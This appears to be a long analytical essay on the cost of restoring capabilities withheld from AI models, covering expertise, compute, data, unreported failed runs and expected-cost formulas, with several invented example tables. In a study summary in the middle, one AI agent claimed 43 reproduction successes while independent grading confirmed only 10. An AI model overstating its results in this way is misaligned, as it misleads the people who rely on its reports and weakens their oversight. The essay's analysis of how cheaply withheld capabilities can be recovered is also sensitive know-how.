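The teams that restored Chameleon's image output needed the judgement to choose which parameters to train, mix data so that improving one ability didn't destroy another, diagnose unstable training, and recognise a bad run even when its training loss looked excellent.

All of this can be put into words. Anyone who reads the five-word instruction "Train only the output head" can skip the search. The ability to work out the equivalent instruction for the next model is much harder to pass on. A published recipe can therefore make repeating one restoration very cheap while leaving the first-time cost for a different model almost unchanged.

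### Hours and wages

The simplest measure of expertise is person-hours multiplied by a wage. It needs only a timesheet, and it expresses labour in dollars, like the other costs. Anole's 4 GPU-hours cost about $2 to $15, while one person-week at $60 an hour (an invented wage, used throughout this section) costs $2,400.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) kept such timesheets at OpenAI for *PaperBench*. They chose 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and, with the papers' authors, turned them into weighted checklists with 8,316 items in total. Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, then tried to replicate four of the papers without seeing the authors' code. Each paper had three independent attempts, and only the best continued after a week. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% of the marks after 48 hours.

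At $60 an hour, those 48 hours come to $2,880 per paper for less than half the job. This figure leaves out the two weaker attempts at each paper. But the timesheets also included time when a machine ran experiments unattended, so the successful person's skilled work took less than 48 hours. Timesheets should record working and waiting time separately.

Even an accurate timesheet leaves out the time a worker previously spent learning. The experienced laser builder's work therefore looks cheap, because it takes only a few days. The restorer has to pay for that learning only if they can't hire someone who already has the experience.

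### The least skill that suffices

A developer may care less about how many hours a restoration takes than about how many people could do it. A restoration that takes a specialist one afternoon may be beyond almost everyone else. Many more people could complete one that takes a hobbyist three months of evenings. The relevant measure is the lowest skill level at which people succeed.

The levels should describe what a person has done, such as following a fine-tuning recipe, training an image generator, or repairing a model with a fault nobody had described. Degrees and written exams are weaker guides because people can pass an exam on something they can't do, as those who "had all the particulars" of the laser might well have.

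A successful restoration gives only an upper limit on the skill required. If four specialists restore a model, a hobbyist might have managed it too. Finding the minimum requires testing less experienced people, including some who fail. The skill required also falls as tools improve. Starace and colleagues let their participants use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so their human baseline included some help from AI.

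### How many attempts succeed

If several independent teams receive the same compute and data, the differences in their results come from expertise and luck. Their success rate is the most direct measure of how scarce the expertise is, and it counts the failures that a report of a single success leaves out. However, a precise estimate requires many teams. If three teams out of five succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If twelve out of twenty succeed, the range is still 36–81%.

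*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the largest record of this kind. It reports Raff's own attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%).

Raff didn't record why the others failed, but he remembers unclear notation, missing steps and "minor" settings that made a big difference. Those settings are much like the laser's lead. He reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once before writing the code. He never reproduced one that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to clusters. He suggests that the papers may leave out details of how to organise a cluster, or that the software for clusters was immature.

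Raff's 63.5% success rate is for one skilled programmer working on papers that interested him, so it isn't the chance that a randomly chosen team will reproduce a given paper, let alone restore a model. He also set no common time limit for his attempts, and the longest took four and a half years on and off. He proposes studying how long papers "survive" attempts to reproduce them, instead of sorting them into reproducible and irreproducible.

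### What a recipe or an adviser saves

The amount of time people save by following advice indicates how much of the expertise can be passed on to others. This measure is useful to a developer who expects the first person who restores the capability to publish a recipe, because it estimates how much less the next restoration will cost.

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and wrote to the authors in 50 cases. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't (4%). The replies may not have caused the whole difference, because authors who answer letters may also write clearer papers, and Raff adds that a reply may have made him more determined. The 50 papers also seem to have been harder than average, since he reproduced 46% of them and 68% of the other 205.

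How much time an adviser's help saves depends on who receives it. An expert may save none, and for a newcomer who would never have finished alone, the time saved can't be calculated. The adviser's own hours also have to be counted.

### A trial that isolates expertise

A small trial could collect all of this at once. Researchers would train a modest image-and-text model, measure its performance, and disable its image output in a way that no paper describes. They would recruit forty people to restore that output and give each the same training images, the same type of processor, 50 GPU-hours and up to 40 hours of working time. A participant would succeed by recovering 80% of the lost performance on a test that participants never see.

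Thirty of the participants would be newcomers who have fine-tuned text models but never an image generator. The researchers would randomly assign them to three groups of ten. The first group would get only the model's documentation, the second would also get a written recipe, and the third would get the recipe plus two hours of calls with someone who had already restored the capability. Either everyone would have the same AI assistant or no one would have one.

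The researchers can't assign experience at random, so they would add ten people who have trained image generators, each matched to a newcomer in the documentation group with a similar score on a written exam. Organizations and Markets' *Measuring Tacit Knowledge* (2016) describes a study by David Chan that used this idea in hospitals, comparing trainee doctors with similar explicit knowledge but different amounts of experience.

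The results below are invented.

| Group | Succeeded (invented) | Hours until half had succeeded (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, documentation only | 2 of 10 | more than 40 |
| Newcomers, written recipe | 6 of 10 | 31 |
| Newcomers, recipe and adviser | 8 of 10 | 19 |
| Experienced, documentation only | 8 of 10 | 16 |

Comparing the top and bottom rows shows how much experience helps when both groups know the same facts. The recipe raises the newcomers' successes from two to six, and this gain reflects the expertise that the restorer managed to write down. The adviser then adds two more successes and saves about twelve hours, presumably by supplying what the recipe leaves out.

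Ten people per group is enough to detect only large effects. If experience made no difference, a gap as wide as two successes versus eight would appear about 2% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap of two or more successes between the recipe and adviser groups about 63% of the time. Reliably distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 80% would take around 80 people per group.

Even the small version would be expensive. Paying forty people for 40 hours each would cost $96,000, and their 2,000 GPU-hours would add about $3,000 at $1.49 each. The result would apply to only one fault in one model, and a second fault might require quite different knowledge.

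### When an agent does the work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. The restorer either pays the agent's provider by the token or runs the agent on rented processors. Either way, the compute bill includes work that would otherwise have been counted as wages.

The first PaperBench scores, from April 2025, are now mostly of historical interest. The best agent in the main test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the marks across all 20 papers. On the three papers where the people earned 41.4%, an agent using OpenAI's o1 earned 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. A 12-hour run cost roughly $400 in fees, which would pay for less than seven hours of labour at $60 an hour.

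Using an agent well also takes skill. Across the 20 papers, o1 scored 13.2% when it could stop early, and 24.4% when Starace and colleagues made it use all its time and prompted it to work in small steps. The same changes appeared to lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

More recently, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, with one attempt per paper. Where code, data and weights had been released, the best agent succeeded with 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without the code.

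Following a published restoration recipe is most like the tasks based on papers with code. Restoring a capability for the first time is harder than any task in the test, because even the papers without code described a method that worked. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents available in 2026 might do better than those tested. The researchers also didn't have people attempt the same tasks for comparison.

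Compute did not limit the agents, which used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available to them. On the papers with the largest compute allowance, they used about 6% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 planned runs, was to write the code for a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs where the agent had to rebuild a method, it checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before using much compute. Experienced researchers also do this, and adding compute does not make up for skipping it.

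The attempts were cheap, though. The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, or $12.21 each, and 73 succeeded:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate = $12.21 / 0.184 ≈ $66.

GPU time made up 78% of this cost, so the agents' own work cost less than $15 per success. A restorer can pay for several cheap agent attempts, most of which will fail, instead of hiring one expensive person who will probably succeed.

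That works only if somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. The agents claimed 128 successes in total. One agent claimed 43, but independent grading confirmed only 10 of its runs. Having a person spend an hour checking each claim would cost $7,680, more than all the runs combined. A restorer with a fixed test and a pass mark can automate most of this checking, which is another reason to choose the target in advance.

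The $66 is also an average over many papers, so a restorer may still fail on a particular paper, however many attempts they pay for. An agent that never examines the output head may fail a hundred times in the same way. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once per paper, so their results can't show how much repetition helps.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model fees and additional GPU credits for each. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Most colleagues who made forecasts had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original researchers reviewed the results as conference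 papers and rejected both.

The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their fee budget unspent.

This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software had similar problems, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain them. Restoration is also easier to judge than open-ended research, because a test score measures how close the model is to its target. Once somebody has identified the part to train, most of the remaining work is engineering of the kind these agents completed. Finding that part is closer to the research they did badly, so a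 restorer who uses an agent may still need an expert for a few hours at the start.

Unlike a dispersed team, an AI agent doesn't lose skill for lack of practice. A provider can retire a hosted agent or refuse the task, but three of the four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested have open weights. A restorer who downloads one can keep using it as long as they have a machine to run it.

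## How much do failed attempts add, and why are they left out?

The published price of a restoration usually covers only the final run, which produced the released model. It leaves out the pilot runs, the runs that went wrong, and whatever other teams spent without getting a result. None of the restorations described so far comes with a full account of these costs. A few developers have published such accounts for whole language models, and their total compute was between 1.6 and 5.6 times that of the final runs. For one stage of fine-tuning, the total was about 35 times that of the final run.

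### Why failures go unreported

Researchers usually write a paper to explain a method that works, and the dead ends would only make it longer. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written by the team behind the 3-billion-parameter language model SmolLM3, criticizes published reports because they "only show what worked". Small runs also go unlogged. Somebody who tries a learning rate for ten minutes and stops may not even save the output. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) looked back at his attempts over eight years to implement the methods of 255 papers, but he had no record of how long he had spent on the failed attempts.

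Staff time rarely appears either, because employers pay salaries whether or not a run works. The bill for a rented processor lists the hours used, but nothing similar shows how much of a researcher's time went into a particular failed run.

A low price also attracts attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that training its model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, and stresses how economical this is. In the next sentence, it says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The disclosure is clear, but people repeat a surprising price more readily than its qualification. Somebody who has restored a capability in 4 GPU-hours has little incentive to publish a larger total that includes failed attempts.

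Groups that fail have the least reason to publish. A team that works on a missing encoder for three months and gives up has no model to share and no result that a conference would accept. Its spending is also the hardest to account for, because a successful team can't report what the others spent. If ten teams each spend $10 on one attempt and only one succeeds, that team can truthfully report a cost of $10 and no failures, although the ten teams spent $100 in total.

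### How large the missing part is

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, start from an existing formula for the compute behind a result:

cost ∝ E × D × H.

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments. They note that researchers commonly report E × D, the cost of a single training run, and most often leave out H. Their own H was large, with 813 development runs behind the OLMo series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. Those runs took 680,000 GPU-hours.

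Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, did the same accounting for Olmo 3, a later family of AI2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table compares these accounts with those of Hugging Face and DeepSeek.

| Project or stage | GPU-hours, final runs | GPU-hours, total | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pretraining and mid-training | 276,480 | 437,760 | 1.6 |
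| OLMo series, up to 2025 | about 970,000 | 1.65 million | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 1.49 million | 8.34 million | 5.6 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 1.28 million | 4.07 million | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 |
| Olmo 3, tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 1,947 | 67,269 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | not given | – |

Most of Hugging Face's 161,280 extra GPU-hours went on more than a hundred ablations, experiments that change one thing to see what difference it makes. Another 46,080 were lost when a problem that appeared only at full scale forced the team to restart after a trillion tokens. An ablation isn't a failure in the same sense, since finding out that a change doesn't help is useful. But the first group to do a job has to spend compute on both.

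Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell compare this with roughly 50% of total compute for the earlier OLMo series, but the 50% in the 2025 paper was the ratio of development to final training. Development of the earlier series accounted for about a third of total carbon emissions and 41% of total GPU-hours, so the increase was steeper than they claim. They attribute it to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own search for good data and settings.

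The Olmo 3 figure still excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that AI2 used to generate synthetic training data. Morrison and colleagues count those separately because AI2 used a different kind of processor for that work, so the hours aren't comparable.

All these figures concern whole models from well-equipped laboratories. AI2 was trying to make its models as good as it could, while a restorer can stop once the model reaches the pass mark. But AI2 had experience with earlier models, and the first person to restore a capability may have no comparable recipe. The table's two kinds of fine-tuning are closest to restoration because they also adjust a finished model with a short final run.

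If the multiples for those two kinds, 14 and 35, applied to Anole, its 4 GPU-hours would become 56 or 138, which is about $84 or $206 at $1.49 an hour. Nobody outside the team knows Anole's true multiple, but even $206 is less than a tenth of the $2,400 for one person-week. Most of the cost of failed runs is probably the time of the people who set them up and worked out what went wrong.

### Is the final run the right figure for a repeat?

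A good argument for reporting only the final run is that a group following a published recipe doesn't have to repeat the failures behind it, so the cost of the final run is closer to what that group will pay. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, from a company called Pluralis, reports that one researcher with a single machine reproduced the main stages of modern fine-tuning within weeks, using an open recipe modelled mainly on SmolLM3's. Hugging Face needed far more machines and people to develop SmolLM3, although it also trained that model from scratch.

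In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for the same effect between companies. If followers can learn from the leaders what works, they should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their computing budget into final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, over later periods.

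MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is hardly different from OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on the Hailuo family of models, whose training compute is uncertain. Leaving that family out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. Denain and Wu, whose analysis was published by the research group Epoch AI, call the evidence inconclusive. Another Epoch AI article, *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, takes the two companies' spending as a sign that borrowed ideas don't remove the cost of experiments.

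Both companies, though, were building new models without a complete recipe to follow, since leading developers publish little about their methods. Someone who repeats a restoration with the same published weights, script and data is in a much better position and may well succeed with one run.

A different base model can require a new search for fine-tuning settings. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the AI2 family, the theory behind fine-tuning is less developed than that behind pretraining, so the team had to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model. One sweep of learning rates needed about 18 hours of running time, with 64 GPUs per job, but was spread over several days because the machines were unstable.

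The cost of the final run also doesn't measure what it takes to restore the capability for the first time. That first-time cost matters more to a developer deciding whether to withhold a capability, because most people will download the first group's restored model if it is shared.

### An experiment that counted its pilots

Counting the pilots can change which method looks best, as Dhoka and colleagues found when they repaired four small language models after deleting some of their layers. They wanted to know whether it pays to plan a repair with short pilot runs. They had six pools of training data, one for each of five abilities and one for general instructions. In 18 of the 21 pilots, they trained the damaged model on a single pool, for 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 tokens. In the other three, they used an equal mix of all six pools for 300,000 tokens and varied which part of the network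 they trained. The pilots used

6 × (30,000 + 100,000 + 300,000) + 3 × 300,000 = 3.48 million tokens.

A planning program then fitted a curve to the pilot results for each ability to predict how far it would recover with more training. The program used these curves to calculate the mix of data that should restore the most overall. Dhoka and colleagues trained on that mix for 1 million tokens and compared the result with a repair that used an equal mix for the same number of tokens.

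Mathematics was the slowest ability to recover in all four models. Planning the mix raised the mathematics scores of two models and slightly lowered those of the other two. Llama reached 0.54 of its original score with the planned mix and 0.38 with the equal mix, while OLMo-2 reached 0.29 and 0.21. A second version of the planner, which gave no credit for exceeding the original model, reached 0.55 on Llama and 0.35 on OLMo-2. Of these four gains, only the second planner's gain on OLMo-2 held up when the analysis also allowed for random differences between training runs. Even so, somebody who left out the pilots could have reported a better repair of two models for 1 million tokens.

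Dhoka and colleagues then ran the equal mix for 4.48 million tokens, the same total as the planner. The next table compares the best planned result for each model with this longer run. The average covers six abilities, with each score capped at the original model's.

| Model | Mathematics, planned | Mathematics, longer equal mix | Average, planned | Average, longer equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
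| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The longer run was ahead on every comparison, but the differences in the averages are small enough to be due to chance. The advantage in mathematics was clearest on SmolLM2, where it also passed the stricter test.

The pilots were too short, so the planner underestimated how much mathematics could improve. On Qwen and SmolLM2, mathematics hardly improved within 300,000 tokens, and the fitted curves levelled off at 0.10 and 0.04. The planner therefore treated more mathematics data as a waste and allocated only 4–12% of the budget to it. With a longer run, mathematics reached 0.29 and 0.34. A short pilot can't show whether an ability is recovering slowly or won't recover at all, and a restorer who drops a method after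 a brief trial risks the same mistake.

Some of the pilots were useful. The three that compared training different parts of the network used 900,000 tokens and correctly showed which option was better for all four models. For three of the models, training only the last three layers instead of small additions to every layer lowered the average by 0.05 to 0.18, more than any choice of data mix did. The Anole team's experience with Chameleon also suggests starting with a test of which part to train.

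The comparison slightly favours the planner, because the 4.48 million tokens don't include the 21 evaluations that followed the pilots. Dhoka and colleagues also ran each pilot only once, so a second set might have produced a different plan. Planning could still save tokens overall if somebody reused one plan for many repairs, but the researchers didn't test that.

### The expected cost of a success

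The ten teams with one success between them are an example of a general rule. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Let S be the cost of a successful attempt, F the cost of a failed one, and E the expected total cost of getting one success. The first attempt either succeeds, at a cost of S, or fails, which costs F and leaves the restorer back at the start with E still to pay:

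E = p × S + (1 − p) × (F + E).

Solving this for E gives

E = S + F × (1 − p) / p.

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the average number of failures before the first success. If every attempt costs $10 and p is 0.1, the restorer fails nine times on average, and

E = $10 + $10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = $100.

When S and F are equal, the formula becomes the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. This calculation gave $66 per success for Salunkhe and colleagues' agents.

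It is worth keeping S and F apart because failures can cost much more than successes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares four AI coding agents on 404 software bugs that each needed changes in several places. With Google's Gemini-cli, a successful repair cost $0.37 and a failed attempt $2.02. The published totals imply that it repaired about 43% of the bugs, so the cost per repaired bug was

$0.37 + $2.02 × 0.57 / 0.43 ≈ $3.05.

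That is eight times the estimate from successful attempts alone. For all four agents, failures cost more than successes, from 1.3 to 5.4 times as much. Failures could cost less when restoring a model, because a person who sees the training loss rise sharply can stop the run early and save most of its cost.

A restorer may succeed for less than the $100 average. With p = 0.1, someone with $50 can pay for five attempts and has a 41% chance of at least one success, and seven attempts raise that to 52%. But there is about a one in ten chance that 22 attempts, costing $220, all fail. A developer has to consider everyone who might try. If ten groups make one independent attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and one success is enough to make the capability available to others if the group shares the model.

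If p varies between tasks and nobody knows its value for a given task, using the average p in the formula underestimates the expected cost. Suppose half of all withheld capabilities are easy to restore, with p = 0.2, and half are hard, with p = 0.02 (both numbers are invented). At $10 an attempt, the easy ones cost $50 on average and the hard ones $500, so the overall average is $275. Putting the average p of 0.11 into the formula gives $91. If the method can't restore a few of the capabilities at all, their expected cost is infinite and there is no finite average.

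### When one attempt affects the next

Real attempts are seldom independent. A team that gets striped images from training the whole network will probably train something else next time, and its chances improve. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second does if the first has failed, and so on. If every attempt costs c, then

E = c × [1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …].

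Each term in the brackets is the probability that the restorer reaches a given attempt, so the terms add up to the expected number of attempts. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after every failure, that number is 3.66. At $10 an attempt, the expected cost is about $37, compared with $100 if the chance stayed at 10%.

Failures can also suggest that the next attempt is less likely to succeed. In the example where capabilities are equally likely to be easy or hard to restore, the first attempt has an 11% chance of success. After ten failures, the capability is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only about a 4% chance. A restorer who has been repeating the same method should by then stop or at least change the method, even though each attempt still takes few resources.

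Learning also makes the repeat cost lower than the first-time cost. If each attempt costs $10 and a published recipe raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%, a group using the recipe pays about $11 on average to succeed, while a group without it pays $100. The difference is the value of what the first group learned, and it can be large even if that group's successful run cost no more than its failed ones.

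### Reporting results against search budget

The formulas above treat each attempt as a pass or a failure, but most runs produce a score. A team that makes many runs and publishes the best score will look better than one that makes few, even if their methods are equally good. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the best score that somebody should expect from each number of runs. If the runs use settings drawn at random, the expected best score after n of them is

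Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum covers every possible score v, and V is the score of one random run. P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the chance that all n runs score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. A team can estimate these probabilities from the runs it has already made, so the curve requires no extra computing.

Suppose a restorer makes ten runs with random settings. Nine recover 20% of the gap and one recovers 80% (invented numbers). The expected best score is 26% after one run, about 45% after five and 59% after ten. Someone who read only that the method recovers 80% of the gap would expect too much from a single run with random settings.

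Dodge and colleagues show that the budget can change which method performs best. In judging the sentiment of film reviews, a simple statistical classifier did better than a neural network with fewer than ten runs, but worse with more. In another comparison, each of three methods did best at a different budget (under two hours, about a day, and ten days). They also estimated the amount of searching needed to reach some published results. One result, published without a budget, would have needed about 18 GPU-days, or 432 GPU-hours. None of the fifty papers they picked at random from a 2018 conference reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

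Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the method's estimate tends to be too low, and they offer an unbiased version. For the ten runs above, the original formula gives 45%. Averaging the best score over every possible group of five runs, which is an unbiased calculation, gives 50%. The correction is worth making, but either figure is far more informative than the single best result.

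A more serious limit is that the method assumes settings are chosen at random. Most restorers use each result to decide what to try next, as the Anole team did when it plotted the weights of the output head. No formula can reconstruct the budget from the scores of such runs, so a complete list of the runs is the only reliable record.

### Teams that gave up

A team that stops after six weeks without succeeding still shows that success would have taken it more than six weeks. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. Leaving such teams out makes a task look quicker than it is.

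Suppose five teams try to restore a capability. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 9 weeks, and two give up, after 3 and 6 weeks. The successful teams take 5 weeks on average. The Kaplan–Meier method, which dates from 1958, uses data from all five teams. It tracks the share of teams that would still be without success if nobody had quit. It takes the events in order, and at each success it multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining teams that didn't succeed at that moment. When a team gives up, the share stays the same, but fewer teams remain for the next step.

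| Week | Event | Teams still trying just before | Multiply by | Share without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | success | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 3 | gives up | 4 | – | 80% |
| 4 | success | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 6 | gives up | 2 | – | 53% |
| 9 | success | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median is week 9, when the share first falls to 50% or below. That is nearly twice the average of the successes. With five teams, the estimate is fragile because it depends on the one team left after week 6. If that team had given up in week 8, the share would have stayed at 53% and there would be no median estimate.

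The method also assumes that the teams that quit had the same prospects as those that carried on. This is reasonable if they quit because a grant ended, but teams often quit because they are failing. If the two teams that quit would never have succeeded, the median is still 9 weeks, but 40% of teams never finish, whereas the table implies that every team would have succeeded by week 9. If both were about to succeed, the median falls to 4 weeks. The reason for quitting is therefore worth recording along with the date.

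The same five teams can be used to check the expected-cost formula. They worked for 24 weeks in total and produced three successes, or 8 team-weeks per success. The formula agrees. A success took 5 weeks on average, a failure took 4.5, and p is 3/5, so

5 + 4.5 × (2/5) / (3/5) = 8.

A group that counted only the successful teams would report 5 team-weeks of labour. The same calculation works for GPU-hours or dollars.

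### How long Raff's reproductions took

Raff applied this kind of analysis to his own attempts to implement published methods. Using his reading software and the history of his code, he could date the start and finish of 90 of his 162 successes. These took 218.8 days on average, with a median of 53.5. A few very long efforts raised the average to about four times the median, so the time a typical success took is a poor guide to the average.

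He treated the papers he never reproduced as censored. He didn't know when he had stopped working on each one, so he assumed 218.8 days for all of them, reasoning that he had probably spent at least as long on the failures as on the successes. Assuming 53.5 days instead gave broadly the same conclusions.

He then estimated how features of a paper affect the rate at which success arrives, using a standard method called a Cox model:

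rate at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a feature such as the number of equations, and each β is the strength of that feature's effect. Readability had the clearest effect. Excellent readability multiplied the rate by 4.46 and low readability by 0.27, so with everything else equal, the success rate was about 16 times as high for the most readable papers as for the least. Part of this effect may be circular, because Raff made all the attempts himself and might have judged a paper less readable if it gave him trouble.

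A simpler model, which used only whether each attempt succeeded, missed the effect of readability and picked out only whether a paper looked intimidating. Recording the time as well as the outcome therefore made the same attempts considerably more informative. The readability result suggests that the cost of repeating a restoration depends heavily on how well the first group writes up its recipe.

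These times count calendar days, including days when Raff was busy with something else, so they can't be converted into person-hours. He also had to leave out the 72 successes he couldn't date, and he warns against treating the results as definitive. A better study would record from the start the working time on every attempt, including failures. He expects such a study, with a group of people instead of one, to take several years.

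## Can the three costs be combined into one number?

The obvious way to combine compute, data and expertise is to price each one and add up the bill:

total = G × p_G + D × p_D + H × p_H.

G is the number of GPU-hours, D the number of examples and H the number of person-hours, and each p is the price of one unit. The total is a good record of what a restorer spent, but a poorer guide to what another group would have to spend or what more money would achieve.

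### Two restorations with the same GPU bill

Suppose one team restores a model's image output with free public pictures and a day of engineering. Another team wants a model to read medieval handwriting, which the developer left out of the training data. The second team needs 20,000 pairs, each made up of a photograph of a few lines and an expert's transcription, and it trains on each pair once. An expert earns $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per pair, so each pair costs $15. All the numbers are invented except the GPU price of $1.49 an hour.

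| | Image output (invented) | Medieval handwriting (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 40 GPU-hours, $60 | 40 GPU-hours, $60 |
| Data | public images, $0 | 20,000 pairs, $300,000 |
| Engineering | 8 hours, $480 | 8 hours, $480 |
| Total | $540 | $300,540 |

A report that gave only GPU-hours would rank the two restorations as equal. In fact the handwriting costs more than 550 times as much.

The table lists the transcribers' 5,000 hours under data. Entering them as person-hours too would count $300,000 twice, so a restorer has to assign each hour to one category before adding up the costs.

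### When more money buys nothing

The bottleneck model describes what the inputs achieve together:

result = min(G/a, D/b, H/c).

Here a, b and c are the amounts full restoration requires, and a result of 1 means the team has reached its target. For the handwriting, they are 40 GPU-hours, 20,000 pairs and 8 hours of engineering. A team with enough processors and engineering but only 5,000 pairs gets min(1, 0.25, 1) = 0.25. Spending $1,490 on another 1,000 GPU-hours would leave the result at 0.25, while spending $15,000 on another 1,000 pairs would raise it to 0.30.

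This is consistent with the additive formula, which only adds up the prices of the inputs. A team that spent the same $300,540 but divided it differently among the inputs might not restore the capability.

Real bottlenecks are softer than the minimum suggests. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, predict a model's loss from a quantity h, which is the sum of three shortages. The model may be too small, its training may be too short, or it may have too few different examples for its size. Their formula is

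loss = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h),

where E is the lowest possible loss and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. In tests on training runs left out of the fitting, it predicted the loss better than every rival formula in 16 of 18 cases.

Suppose the shortages are 0.02 for size, 0.03 for training and 0.45 for data (invented numbers). Then h is 0.50, and the loss lies 33% of the way from E to L₀. Removing the training shortage lowers that only to 32%, while halving the data shortage lowers it to 22%. Extra compute still helps a little, but the loss depends mostly on the largest shortage.

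### Trading compute for data

One input can often replace another up to a point. A restorer who is short of pairs can train on the same ones several times, which uses compute in place of data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats the usual rule that this loses little compared with using new data, up to about four passes.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured this exchange on models of 14 to 600 million parameters. They expect the four-pass rule to hold only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and larger models or more plentiful text to justify fewer passes. Their formula for repetition amounts to

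effective data = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))].

D is the amount of unique data, r is the number of extra passes over it, and R is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of D. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted values give an R of about 4, so even endless repetition would make the text worth no more than about five times its actual amount.

The next table applies an R of 4 to the handwriting. The combination in each row gives the same performance as 20,000 pairs used once, so the rows trace an equal-performance curve, which economists call an isoquant. The last two columns give the cost of pairs and GPU time at two prices per pair. The lower price is about what *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports for pairs of summaries that one language model wrote and another judged.

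| Different pairs | Passes | GPU-hours | Cost at $15 a pair | Cost at 2 cents a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 40 | $300,060 | $460 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 43 | $150,064 | $264 |
| 5,000 | 6.5 | 65 | $75,098 | $198 |
| 4,100 | 15 | 123 | $61,683 | $265 |
| 4,000 or fewer | impossible | – | – | – |

Between the first two rows, each extra GPU-hour replaces about 3,300 pairs. Between 5,000 and 4,100 pairs, it replaces only about 16. At $15 a pair, even 16 pairs cost far more than a GPU-hour, so the restorer should buy as few pairs as possible and repeat them many times. At 2 cents a pair, the row with 5,000 pairs is the cheapest. Under Bryant and Liu's formula, too, the best dataset gets smaller and the number of passes rises as data becomes more expensive.

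The true curve for the handwriting would look different. Qin and colleagues trained models from scratch on general text, and in their fits R rises as the dataset shrinks, whereas the table keeps it at 4. In their formula, extra passes also never lower performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that beyond a certain point, spending compute on more passes makes a model worse, and that larger models reach that point sooner.

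### Trading compute for skill

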